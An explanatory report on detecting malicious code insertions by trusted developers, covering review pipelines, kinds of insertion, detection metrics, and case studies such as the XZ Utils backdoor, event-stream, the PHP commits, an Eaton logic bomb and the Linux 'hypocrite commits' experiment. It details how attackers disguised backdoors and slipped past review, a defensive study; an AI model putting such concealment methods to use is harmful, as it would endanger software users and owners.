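# Automated review of code changes for malicious insertions by trusted developers

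## What counts as a malicious insertion, and how are code changes normally checked?

Automated review of code changes uses software to examine edits to a program before they reach the people who run it. Most of that review looks for honest mistakes. Malicious insertions, which are code changes intended to harm the program's owner or users but passed off as ordinary work, are harder to catch. They are hardest to catch when the author is a trusted developer, someone with legitimate rights to contribute to the code or approve it, such as an employee or the maintainer of an open-source project.

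Several kinds of tool could help detect malicious changes. Static analysis examines code without running it. Other tools run the old and new versions of a program and compare their behaviour, or search a project's history for changes that look out of character. Developers now also ask language models to comment on changes. Malicious changes are a concern for companies that build AI models too, because ordinary code trains those models and protects their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All these tools are used within a checking routine that most software teams already follow, so what is left for them to catch depends on what that routine misses.

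### From a developer's machine to the user

Suppose a developer wants to edit the login code of a file server. She works on a copy of the code on her own machine, where nobody checks her changes. When the edit works, she records it as a commit, a saved change to the project's repository with an author, a time and a short message. The author's name is weak evidence of who made the change, because Git, the standard system for keeping such records, accepts whatever name the user has set. Hosting platforms compensate by tying activity to accounts with a login. Project owners can also require a cryptographic signature on every commit, an option described in *About protected branches*, a guide from the hosting platform GitHub. But a signature identifies a key, and anyone who gets the key can sign.

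She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her commits to the shared code. It has a title, a description and a diff, which shows the lines she added and removed. The industry guidelines Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025) set out what should happen next. Version 1.2 added a "Source Track", which covers threats from writing, reviewing and managing source code. SLSA's *Source* requires the hosting system to show changes to text in a readable form. It recommends the same for other files, for instance by rendering an image so that reviewers don't have to judge its raw bytes.

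A colleague reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes. At the highest of SLSA's four source levels, two trusted people must agree to every change, usually the author and one reviewer. On GitHub, a repository owner can set the number of approvals required and insist on one from the person responsible for that part of the code. The owner can also have GitHub cancel an approval if the diff changes afterwards. Without such a rule, the merged code may differ from what the reviewer approved.

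Continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each change, usually runs while the reviewer is reading the change. Some projects add a short fuzzing run, which tries the program on many generated inputs to provoke unusual behaviour and reports crashes and memory errors. Because developers are waiting for the result, fuzzing in CI often lasts only about ten minutes, according to Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) in *Not In My Git Yard*. They also point out that existing CI cannot detect something like a hard-coded password, because it doesn't break any tests or cause a crash.

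Once reviewers have approved the change and the tests have passed, the developer merges it into the protected branch, which holds the code the team ships. Busy projects use a merge queue, which repeats the checks on her change combined with everyone else's latest work.

Users usually install a release package, a bundle of files that someone builds from the repository, and its contents can differ from the repository's code. Kokkonis and colleagues distinguish three ways to introduce a backdoor: through a commit, through a tampered package, or through another project's code on which the program depends. In 2010 and 2011, attackers used the second method against the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd by replacing their packages on the distribution servers, so the malicious code was not in the commits that reviewers would check. SLSA addresses package tampering through provenance, a signed record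 of the source and the steps that produced a package, which a user or package registry can check against the expected source and steps.

Provenance does not help if the build instructions are themselves malicious, as in the 2024 attack on the compression library XZ Utils. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), which records a meeting of software companies, quotes one participant as saying, "Build scripts is where everyone has blind spots." One reason is that tools for tracing calls between functions do not work on build scripts.

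### Four kinds of insertion

A malicious insertion may be intended to give someone unauthorized access, leak secrets, or make a program produce wrong answers. The table lists four kinds, with an invented example of each.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Hidden functionality that gives whoever knows its trigger access or privileges they should not have | A login routine accepts one secret password for every account |
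| Disguised vulnerability | A deliberately planted flaw that looks like an honest mistake | A rewritten file reader no longer checks the length of its input |
| Exfiltration logic | Code that sends secrets, data or model weights to a place they should not go | A crash reporter also uploads the server's access keys |
| Sabotage of results | Code that makes a program's output wrong or worse without stopping it | A scoring script miscounts some answers, so a poor model looks good |

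The kinds overlap, and some attacks fit none of them well. SLSA's list of known attacks includes one on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor's commit redirected funds to the contractor. Sources also use the terms differently. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) treats a disguised vulnerability as a type of backdoor and calls it a "bugdoor".

Backdoors have the most exact definition. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, breaks them into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. *ROSA*, by Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), includes a constructed example with all four parts in sudo, a standard Unix tool for running commands as another user. The input source is the password the user types. The trigger is a comparison with one fixed word. The payload overwrites the result of the real password check, and the privileged state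 is the power to run commands as someone else. If any part is missing, the backdoor does not work. A detector may therefore look for any of the parts, but finding a suspicious comparison does not by itself show that it leads to a privileged state.

### Three kinds of author

An employee or maintainer who turns malicious already has the necessary rights and earned them honestly. The SushiSwap contractor is one example. A milder one may be a case in *Anomalicious* (2021), in which an employee of the code-completion company Kite committed advertising pop-ups to minimap, a package for a text editor.

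Other people do honest work to gain rights they plan to abuse. The owner of event-stream, an open-source package, gave elevated privileges to a contributor who then added a backdoor. Until such a person makes the malicious commit, their record can be identical to an honest volunteer's.

An outsider with a stolen account or key is not a trusted developer, but their change arrives under a trusted developer's name. In 2021 someone added a backdoor to the programming language PHP under a maintainer's identity. Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories*, attribute this to a compromised signing key, while SLSA and Kokkonis and colleagues describe a break-in at the project's Git server. Either way, the name on the commit did not show who made it. Defenders have an advantage against an outsider that they lack against a malicious employee,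 because the outsider may not share the real developer's habits, and the developer may notice a commit they never made.

### Which checks lose force when the author is trusted

Some of the checks along the path apply to the person submitting the change, not to the code. By default, GitHub does not run a first-time contributor's CI workflows until someone approves them, a rule meant to stop strangers from using up computing time. This rule does not stop a trusted developer, who also passes login and signature checks because their account and key are genuine. GitHub's branch protections also do not apply to administrators unless the owner changes the default setting.

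A trusted developer's change still needs human approval, but the value of that approval depends on how closely the reviewer reads. The usual advice is to read newcomers' changes most closely. *2020 State of the Octoverse* calls careful peer review the last line of defence, "especially of changes from new committers". This makes sense if most of the danger comes from strangers, but it means established colleagues' changes get the least scrutiny.

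SLSA's threat list includes three ways to make code review ineffective that its guidelines do not address: two trusted people collude, a harmless-looking change deceives a reviewer, or a reviewer approves a change without reading it. For collusion, SLSA suggests more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. The problem may be worse in open source, where people once hoped that many readers would find every bug. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 12 participants from six US government agencies, one of whom said that no one is really looking at and reviewing the code. This is one official's impression rather than a measurement, but the published summary records no one disputing it.

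Compilers, tests, static analysers and fuzzers give the same result whoever wrote the code, which is the main advantage of automated review against insiders. This advantage is lost if an insider can alter the tests or CI settings unnoticed, so changes to those files need at least as much scrutiny as changes to the program.

Some organisations try to remove trust from the process altogether. One participant in the companies' meeting described a policy of assuming that any commit could be malicious, and others agreed. The government participants were divided, with some favouring partial trust because buyers of commercial software cannot see the work, although they know the vendor, and users of open-source software often do not know who did the work they can see.

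### Why intent is the difficulty

Suppose a check flags the edit to the login code. Whether it has found an attack may be impossible to tell from the code.

Thomas and Francillon model a program as a set of states with transitions between them. They compare the program its developer designed, the program that actually exists, and the program its user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third. Sometimes the code is enough to show that a backdoor is intentional. If it contains an explicit route from the trigger to the payload, such as a comparison with a fixed password, they class the backdoor as intentional because somebody wrote that route.

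In other cases the route exists only because of what looks like a bug, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker overwrite memory. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor if evidence from outside the code suggests that the developer intended it, and an accidental vulnerability otherwise. The two are technically indistinguishable, so an investigator has to look at who made the change, when they made it, and whether there was a legitimate reason for it. Thomas and Francillon accept that this gives no proof.

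They applied the scheme to eleven real backdoors and found an explicit route in every one, so none was deniable. This is only weak evidence that deniable backdoors are rare, because one that nobody suspected would be recorded as an ordinary bug and left out of any list of known backdoors.

Honest mistakes are also far more common. *2020 State of the Octoverse* reports that only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent developers about vulnerabilities in their dependencies concerned explicitly malicious activity. The malicious share of distinct flaws could be quite different, because a single flaw in a popular package sets off many alerts. Still, a reviewer who finds a flaw and assumes it was a mistake will usually be right, and a developer who disguises a deliberate vulnerability as a mistake exploits that assumption.

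A missing length check endangers users whether the developer left it out by accident or on purpose, and a tool that gets it fixed stops any attack that relies on it. Intent matters when then deciding whether to withdraw the author's access and reread everything else they wrote. A single commit gives little evidence of intent, but one participant in the companies' meeting thought that all of a person's commits over time would reveal more.

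A backdoor, by contrast, is hard to detect because its code may contain no bug. The altered sudo, for example, does what its author intended. Kokkonis and colleagues note that a well-made backdoor should not crash the program when triggered, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss it. The PHP commit was described as a typo fix. Ganz and colleagues argue that neither a static analyser nor a vulnerability detector would flag its code as insecure without information about the context, because such tools are designed to find unintentional defects.

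A backdoor makes a program do something outside its purpose, so a reviewer must know what the program is for to recognize one. Ganz and colleagues doubt that reviewers usually know enough. In a large project that knowledge is spread over many specialists, and in a small one nobody has time to cross-check every commit.

### How to measure a check

Researchers describe a check's performance with four numbers. Suppose a tool gives each of ten changes a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The two malicious changes score 0.9 and 0.4, and the eight harmless ones score 0.7, 0.45, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the team flags everything above 0.5, it flags one malicious change and one harmless one.

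The detection rate is the share of malicious changes that the check flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags, here one of eight, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are malicious, here one of two, or 50%. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.35, the tool catches both malicious changes, but the false-alarm rate doubles to 25%.

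The fourth number, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the tool scores a random malicious change above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 16 pairs of one malicious and one harmless change. The malicious change with score 0.9 scores above all eight harmless ones and the one with score 0.4 scores above six, which makes 14 of 16, or 0.875. AUROC is useful for comparing tools, but a team cannot predict from it how many alarms to expect.

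Calculating any of these four numbers requires knowing which changes are malicious. Experimenters usually know because they planted the changes. In a working repository, nobody can be sure that an unflagged change is harmless, so the true detection rate is unknown. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer. With 800 harmless changes instead of eight, the threshold of 0.5 and the same two rates would give one true alarm and 100 false ones.

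## How did known insertions by trusted developers get in, and how were they found?

The best-documented malicious insertion is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free compression programs that most Linux systems include. The developer who added the backdoor used the name "Jia Tan", presumably a pseudonym, and had done useful work on the project for more than two years beforehand.

### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

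In 2021 XZ Utils depended on one volunteer, Lasse Collin, and development had nearly stopped. That October, Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and Collin began merging them early in 2022.

Then others, including "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began to complain that patches waited too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. The programmer Russ Cox quotes their emails in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. By the end of June 2022 he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the complainers' email addresses had appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Cox concludes that the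 complainers were probably fake identities, created to push Collin into sharing control.

By the end of 2022 Tan could merge changes without asking anyone. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs Tan's work from the project's commits, GitHub activity and emails. Tan moved the project to GitHub, maintained its automated tests, answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's code. Most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translations, which build credibility without attracting much scrutiny. Only eight commits, all from 2024, were malicious.

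Collin later reread Tan's work and marked many of the commits "OK" in notes published on Tukaani, the project's website. Some commits had small, ordinary bugs, and others fixed real ones. Before 2024, a tool looking for malicious code in XZ would have had almost nothing to find.

In November 2021, Tan replaced a printing function in a different project, the library libarchive, with a less safe one, and the project accepted the change. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, could not say whether the change was related to the XZ attack. It may have been a disguised vulnerability or just a poor edit.

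### The groundwork

The first changes that mattered to the attack came in 2023, and none of them contained malicious code. Google was already testing XZ continuously through OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for important open-source projects, and in March Tan became the contact for the bug reports. In June someone calling himself "Hans Jansen" contributed support for "indirect functions", a feature that lets a program choose the fastest version of a routine as it starts. The change looked like a small speed improvement, and Collin helped rework and merge it. The backdoor later used this feature to run its code.

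In July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn off indirect functions whenever it built XZ. Tan said the feature did not work with the fuzzing tools, which seems to have been true. An OSS-Fuzz bot labels such requests as ready to merge if they come from a listed contact who has contributed to the project before. Tan met both conditions, and Lins and colleagues report that approval followed quickly. A Google engineer later explained that each project's developers decide which parts of it OSS-Fuzz tests.

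### What Tan committed and what Tan left out

On 23 February 2024 Tan committed binary test files, two of which contained most of the backdoor in scrambled form. A compression library needs such files, including broken ones, to test how it handles bad input. According to a note in the same directory that predated Tan's involvement, developers had made many of the files by hand, and no better source code for them existed.

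The files did nothing by themselves. The instructions for unpacking them were in an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a script that helps configure the build. Tan put this copy only in the release package for version 5.6.0, published the next day, so GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository contained the test files but not the altered script. Many Linux distributions built XZ from Tan's package, which contained both.

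Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that the trigger code never entered the repository. He also confirms that Tan created and signed the packages, so their signatures were genuine. Tan had also made the packages for several earlier versions, which Collin found clean. A distributor who had checked those carefully would have had more reason to trust the next one.

Tan also disabled xz's use of Landlock, a Linux safety feature that lets a program give up access to files it does not need. The build checks whether Landlock is available by compiling a tiny test program. A stray full stop kept that program from compiling, so xz was always built without the protection. The purpose of the change is unknown, but it was probably not part of the attack on SSH, because Landlock protects the xz command and the SSH backdoor was in the library.

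Cox places this commit's typo in a script called configure, but Collin's notes place it in the file CMakeLists.txt. Collin is probably right because he maintains the code. The commit lists Collin as the committer. Cox suspected that Collin had simply missed the full stop, and Collin later found no signs of forged committer names, which supports Cox's suspicion.

### What the backdoor did to SSH logins

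The target was OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, which starts and stops services. Systemd's library loaded XZ's library, liblzma. On those systems, the backdoor ran inside the OpenSSH server whenever the server started.

The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a user's key. Ordinary users could still log in as before. If a request came from someone holding one particular private key, the backdoor took a command from the request and ran it with full administrator rights before the login was complete. A tester could hardly have triggered this by trying inputs, because it required the private key, which only the attacker had.

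### How Andres Freund noticed

Andres Freund, a Microsoft employee who worked on the PostgreSQL database, was using Debian's development version when he noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma, up from 0.3. The backdoor caused the delay by searching the program's memory for the function it was designed to replace. Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the code to the XZ project. He alerted Debian and other distributors on 28 March 2024 and the public the next day.

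Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for misuse of memory, but others had seen them before him. By 4 March Red Hat's distributions were getting Valgrind errors at the backdoor's entry point. The automated check had worked, but Tan, the attacker, was responsible for explaining its warnings. Tan committed a supposed fix on 8 March, then replaced the two test files the next day, saying that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The replacement was the real fix, and version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

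The backdoored versions reached Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux, according to *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, a summary by CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software. Most of these were test versions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The attack might also have failed by accident, because on 5 March systemd's developers had merged a change that would have cut the link between OpenSSH and liblzma in later versions. The change was part of a general effort to reduce dependencies.

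### Could a reviewer of commits have seen it?

Most of the traces were visible to anyone who read the right repository.

| Trace | Where it was | Could a reviewer of commits have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| New contact for fuzzing reports, March 2023 | OSS-Fuzz's repository | Yes, but Collin approved it and Tan really was a maintainer |
| Support for indirect functions, June 2023 | XZ repository | Yes, as a plausible speed improvement |
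| Indirect functions turned off in fuzzing, July 2023 | OSS-Fuzz's repository | Yes, with a valid technical reason; someone watching only XZ would have missed it |
| Binary test files, February 2024 | XZ repository | The files, yes; the code inside them, no |
| Disabled sandbox check, February 2024 | XZ repository | Yes, as one wrong character in readable text |
| Replaced test files, March 2024 | XZ repository | The replacement, yes; its purpose, no |
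| Altered build script, February 2024 | Release package only | No |

In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen concludes that even a careful packager could not have recognised the attack while importing the new version. Tan pushed the test files straight to the main branch without a pull request, an explanation or accompanying test code. That looks bad in hindsight, but Kekäläinen points out that many honest commits look just as sloppy.

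Freund's observation that version 5.6.0 did not use the two files in any test is a weaker clue than it sounds. According to Collin's notes, XZ's test script picks up every file in the directory that fits a naming pattern, so adding a file was enough to add a test. SLSA's advice to show reviewers a rendered version of binary files would not have helped much either, since a deliberately corrupt compressed file has nothing meaningful to render.

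The broken sandbox check was probably the best chance of detection. An automated test could have caught it without anyone reading the diff, by building XZ on a machine known to support Landlock and failing if the build did not find Landlock. Requiring a second person's approval might not have helped, because the obvious second person was Collin, who had merged the indirect functions and apparently let the broken sandbox check through.

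### Comparing the release package with the repository

Reviewing commits cannot catch a script that is only in the release package. Comparing the package with the repository could expose it, but the two often differ for good reasons. Maintainers add manuals and ready-made build scripts so that users need fewer tools. In XZ 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025, one generated script alone adds 26,434 lines that are not in the repository. That release also contains a legitimate build-to-host.m4, so the file's presence in 5.6.0 was not suspicious in itself. Kekäläinen found that the altered copy had a version number of 30, where genuine copies had 3 or 5, a small oddity that an expert might have noticed.

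Distributions could skip these packages and build from the repository. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the snapshot that the hosting platform generates automatically. The researchers could not trace the source of nine, and the rest used packages that the developers had made or distributed separately.

Reproducible builds offer a more exact comparison. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. This lets outsiders check that a program comes from the source its publisher names. If that source is a tampered package, everyone reproduces the backdoor, so the check has to start from the repository. PostgreSQL does this by making its release package reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it and compare. Each project's maintainers have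 to choose to do this.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a method that distributions could use without the maintainers' help. NixOS, the Linux distribution Malka works on, has to build XZ from the release package early, before the tools for building it from the repository are available. Malka would build it again later from GitHub's snapshot and compare the results. If the package differs from the repository only in harmless ways, the two compiled libraries should be identical.

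For the backdoored version 5.6.1, the two libraries were identical, so the method found nothing. The backdoor installed itself only when it detected a build of a Debian or Red Hat-style package, and NixOS does not build those. After Malka set one variable to imitate such a build, the libraries differed. The one from Tan's package was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function belonging to the backdoor. The method can work, but it shows a distribution only code that affects its own builds, so Debian or Fedora would have had to run the comparison to catch this attack.

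It also requires programs that build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the basic toolset of NixOS from 17 points between 2017 and 2023. XZ was reproducible every time, but one or two other packages were not at 12 of the 17 points.

A more basic objection is that an attacker can respond by committing the whole backdoor. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion on a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing part of the backdoor there too. Another participant replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have run into it sooner. Both points seem right to me, and neither removes the need for commit review.

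 Package comparison forces the attacker to put the whole attack where reviewers can read it, and somebody still has to recognise it there.

Foreman, a tool described in *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), would have flagged the XZ backdoor wherever the script was. It divides a build into phases and limits which files each phase may read. For XZ, the researchers barred the compile phase from the directory of test files, since compiling a program should not normally require its test data. Foreman then warned about exactly the two files that contained the backdoor. The researchers wrote the rule knowing how the attack worked, but it makes sense for many projects and does not depend on the details of this backdoor.

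Another approach is to compare the compiled program with its previous version. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could summarise the differences between compiled copies of liblzma 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judge whether the changes were malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged the backdoor. The smaller GPT-5 mini called the changes harmless when using its own summaries, but flagged them when using GPT-5's. This is only one case, and the models may have learned about the attack in training, since it had been public for more than a year.

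### event-stream

Jia Tan was unusually patient. In 2018 a stranger called right9ctrl, who had made some useful contributions to event-stream, a JavaScript package with more than 1.5 million downloads a week, gained control of it by offering to maintain it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used the package and got nothing from maintaining it, so he handed it over.

In September right9ctrl released a version that depended on a new package, flatmap-stream. A reviewer of event-stream's commits would have seen only the added dependency. Checking flatmap-stream's repository would not have helped, because the files there looked innocent. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* explains that the malicious code was only in the copy published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, inside a file compressed into a form people rarely read. At the time npm did not require a published package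 to match its public repository. As with XZ, comparing the two could have exposed the difference.

The code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet whose build included event-stream, and stole users' private keys. It was encrypted and stayed inactive in other programs, which helped it go unnoticed for more than two months, according to Security Affairs. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports about 8 million downloads by then.

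The malicious code was discovered because the attacker carelessly used an outdated cryptographic function, which made an unrelated development tool print a warning. Ayrton Sparling, a computer science student, traced the warning to flatmap-stream and reported it. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* records that its security team heard about the problem on 26 November and removed the malicious packages.

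### The PHP commits

On 28 March 2021, an impostor pushed two malicious commits to PHP's main repository, one under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created the language, and the other under that of Nikita Popov, one of its leading developers. The commits added a backdoor that let an attacker run code on a web server by sending a specially made request header.

The PHP backdoor's code was all in the repository, in readable text, and other developers found it within hours while routinely reading new commits. Kokkonis and colleagues note that it never reached an official release. Popov at first suspected a break-in at the project's Git server. About a week later, he had dropped that explanation and thought a leaked user database might be the cause. Researchers have since used the backdoor to test automated detectors.

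### An employee's "kill switch"

Insertions inside companies rarely become public unless they lead to a trial. One such trial involved a software developer at Eaton, a power-management company, who lost some of his responsibilities and system access in a 2018 reorganisation. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers by endlessly creating new tasks, and code that deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a logic bomb, code that stays inactive until some condition is met. It checked whether his account was still enabled in the company's directory, and locked everyone else out if it was not. Eaton suspended his access on 9 September 2019, which triggered the logic bomb and affected thousands of users around the world.

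The company's engineers found the code while investigating the crashes. It was running under his user ID, on a server that only he had access to as a developer, so a colleague reviewing shared code might never have seen it. A federal jury in Cleveland convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. Insiders have also tampered with AI development. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training.

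### The four cases compared

| Case | Author's access | Where the code lay | Time to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Maintainer, after about a year of contributions | Test files in the repository; trigger only in the release package | 33 days after release | Slow logins and memory errors |
| event-stream, 2018 | Maintainer, after offering to take over | Published package of a new dependency | More than two months | A warning about an outdated function |
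| PHP, 2021 | None of its own; used maintainers' names | Repository | Hours | Developers reading new commits |
| Eaton, 2019 | Employee | A company server only he could use | Only after it caused damage | Server crashes |

The PHP case was the only one in which someone found the malicious code by reading a commit, and the only one in which the whole attack was in a shared repository. People discovered the others because the code slowed something down, set off a warning or broke something.

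The table also includes only cases that were discovered, so it cannot show how often such code gets through. A backdoor that ran quickly and caused no errors would be missing from it. Kekäläinen fears that Debian may contain similar undiscovered backdoors. Attempts that fail early may also leave little record, though at least one was reported. In April 2024, Openwall (2024), which hosts the mailing list where Freund posted his warning, relayed a report from the OpenJS Foundation of a failed attempt to take over a project.

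## How often do human reviewers catch a disguised vulnerability?

To estimate how often reviewers catch a disguised vulnerability, researchers have to plant flaws themselves or count the accidental ones that slip past review. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried both on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They studied what they called "hypocrite commits", small patches (proposed changes, which kernel developers usually send by email) that fix a minor problem while creating a serious one.

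### Immature vulnerabilities

A vulnerability often needs several conditions, which can lie in different parts of a program. Wu and Lu mostly studied the use-after-free, which needs three: the program releases a piece of memory, it uses that memory, and the use comes after the release. If one condition is missing, the program is safe for now, and Wu and Lu call this an immature vulnerability. A patch that supplies the missing condition completes the vulnerability, even if the patch looks harmless on its own.

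Bug-finding tools generally don't report immature vulnerabilities, because they aren't bugs yet. Kernel maintainers tend to refuse patches that would remove them, since their rules for stable versions require every patch to fix a real bug. Wu and Lu found these refusals understandable in a project that receives more than 400 bug reports a day.

In the study's threat model, the attacker is an outsider who may send only patches of fewer than 30 lines that add no features. The maintainers are honest and check every patch by eye and with some simple tools. The model leaves out trusted developers, who can submit much larger changes.

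Wu and Lu traced the kernel's known vulnerabilities back to the commits that introduced them and found that minor patches had accidentally caused 9.8%, or 138 cases. Maintainers wrote 37.3% of the patches behind those cases, compared with 47.8% of a sample of 500 recent minor patches. On those figures, a maintainer's minor patch was roughly two-thirds as likely as anyone else's to introduce a known vulnerability.

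### A one-line fix that did harm

One of the 138 was CVE-2019-12819, a vulnerability in the kernel's network code. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. When the kernel failed to register a network component, one function did not lower that component's count, so the memory might never be freed. Kurusa added one line to *drivers/net/phy/mdio_bus.c* to lower the count, explaining that the kernel required this after a failed registration.

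That was correct as a general rule, but most drivers that called the function already released the component themselves after a failure. With the new line in place, they tried to use memory the kernel had already freed. A reviewer reading the diff would have seen one line that followed the rules, but not the code elsewhere that made it dangerous.

The flaw lasted about five years. A memory-error detector exposed it during fuzzing, and Yue (2019) removed the line. In September 2021, another developer put the same line back while trying to fix a memory leak. Lunn (2021), who had approved the line's removal two years earlier, approved the change, and it was in the kernel's networking code by the next day.

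Carpenter (2021) noticed a day later and asked for the patch to be reversed. He thought the line should have stood out, because the function's other error-handling code carefully avoided that call. Skripkin, who reversed the patch, considered it right in principle but said the surrounding code needed broader repairs. Nobody had tried to hide anything either time, and the reviewer had seen the problem before.

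### How Wu and Lu calculated a catch rate

To estimate how often maintainers stop such flaws, Wu and Lu collected use-after-free vulnerabilities from January 2015 to August 2020. They divided the number that maintainers caught during review by the total of those caught and those merged:

catch rate = caught ÷ (caught + merged)

Reviewers caught 56.6% of vulnerabilities in the baseline case. They caught 19.4% in patches involving concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and their order can vary, and between 36% and 42% in three other kinds of hard-to-follow code.

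Wu and Lu call these figures upper bounds because they leave out merged flaws that nobody has found yet. But the count of caught flaws may also be incomplete, since a maintainer may reject a patch as wrong without identifying the use-after-free, or its author may withdraw it after a test fails. Missing those cases would make the calculated rate too low, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the calculated one.

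The baseline may also overstate how often reviewers catch flaws. When Wu and Lu compared how long flaws had survived, they excluded those that fuzzing had found, to imitate ordinary review. If they excluded the same flaws when calculating the catch rate, the baseline omits flaws that human readers had missed and only a machine found.

The figures describe accidental flaws. They are good evidence that kernel reviewers miss many use-after-free flaws, especially where concurrency is involved. An attacker who can choose where to plant a flaw would probably pick a spot where reviewers are more likely to miss it, so they may catch deliberate flaws less often than accidental ones.

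Wu and Lu add that an attacker whose patch is blocked can try another. At a catch rate of 56.6%, at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 82% of the time. This assumes that reviewers learn nothing from earlier attempts, but in Wu and Lu's own live test, the reviewers did learn from them.

### What happened to the test patches

In August 2020 Wu and Lu sent patches to kernel developers from Gmail accounts under invented names, including "James Bond". If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they planned to point out the flaw immediately and supply a correct fix. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) report that they did this and that maintainers agreed not to go ahead with the patches in "all the three cases". A reader would naturally conclude that reviewers had approved three flawed patches.

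The public emails show something different. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, traces what happened to five patches. Four were from the experiment, and the researchers said they had sent the fifth under a false name by accident.

| Patch | First reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After a week | The maintainer accepted it, and it was correct |
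| 2 | After 7 hours | Maintainers rejected it as invalid; it copied an earlier bad patch |
| 3 | After about 4.5 hours | A reviewer found it incorrect and suggested changes, which the sender ignored |
| 4 | After six days | The maintainer found it incorrect, and the sender apologised |
| 5 (not part of the test) | None | Developers ignored it because they knew by then that the name was false |

Patch 1 was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood how the kernel handles that kind of driver, but their paper presented it as flawed. Kroah-Hartman (2021), a senior kernel maintainer, later removed the patch because the kernel does not knowingly accept anonymous contributions.

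The advisory board concluded that review had worked as intended, since developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. The university team sent a message accepting the board's findings and confirming that the experiment had consisted of three invalid patches and one valid one. Cook (2021), a board member, replied to the message on the kernel mailing list.

But developers can reject a patch without spotting the flaw planted in it. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, also investigated. It found that developers had rejected the three buggy patches for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". Patch 2, for example, repeated a change that kernel developers already knew was bad.

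One reviewer disputes that the patch he reviewed contained the planted flaw. In a comment below Corbet (2021), *Looking back at the UMN episode*, he recalls the researchers telling him that he had caught some bugs but missed the use-after-free. He says he replied that there was none, because another part of the code still held the memory. If he was right, two of the four test patches lacked the vulnerability the researchers meant to plant. Outsiders evidently find it hard to write a disguised vulnerability that works, but a maintainer who knows the code well would have less trouble.

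None of this evidence gives a general catch rate. The Shape of Code's *Software engineering experiments* (2021) objects that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics, and that the paper never reports how many passed review. The sample is also too small to show much from the kernel developers having stopped all three. Reviewers who stopped only 37% of such patches would still stop three out of three about one time in twenty.

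### Rereading 435 commits

In April 2021 a member of the same research group sent the kernel developers more poor patches. Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment and asked his colleagues to stop accepting work from the university. They then reread the group's 435 earlier commits. The board thanked 85 developers for helping, according to a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

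The reviewers found 349 of the 435 commits correct. Another 39 needed fixing, and other developers had already fixed or reverted 25, which makes 64 faulty commits, or about 15% of the total. The 39 appear to include test patch 1, which was correct but submitted under a false name. Of the rest, 12 no longer mattered because the code had been removed, nine predated the research group, and one had been withdrawn by its author.

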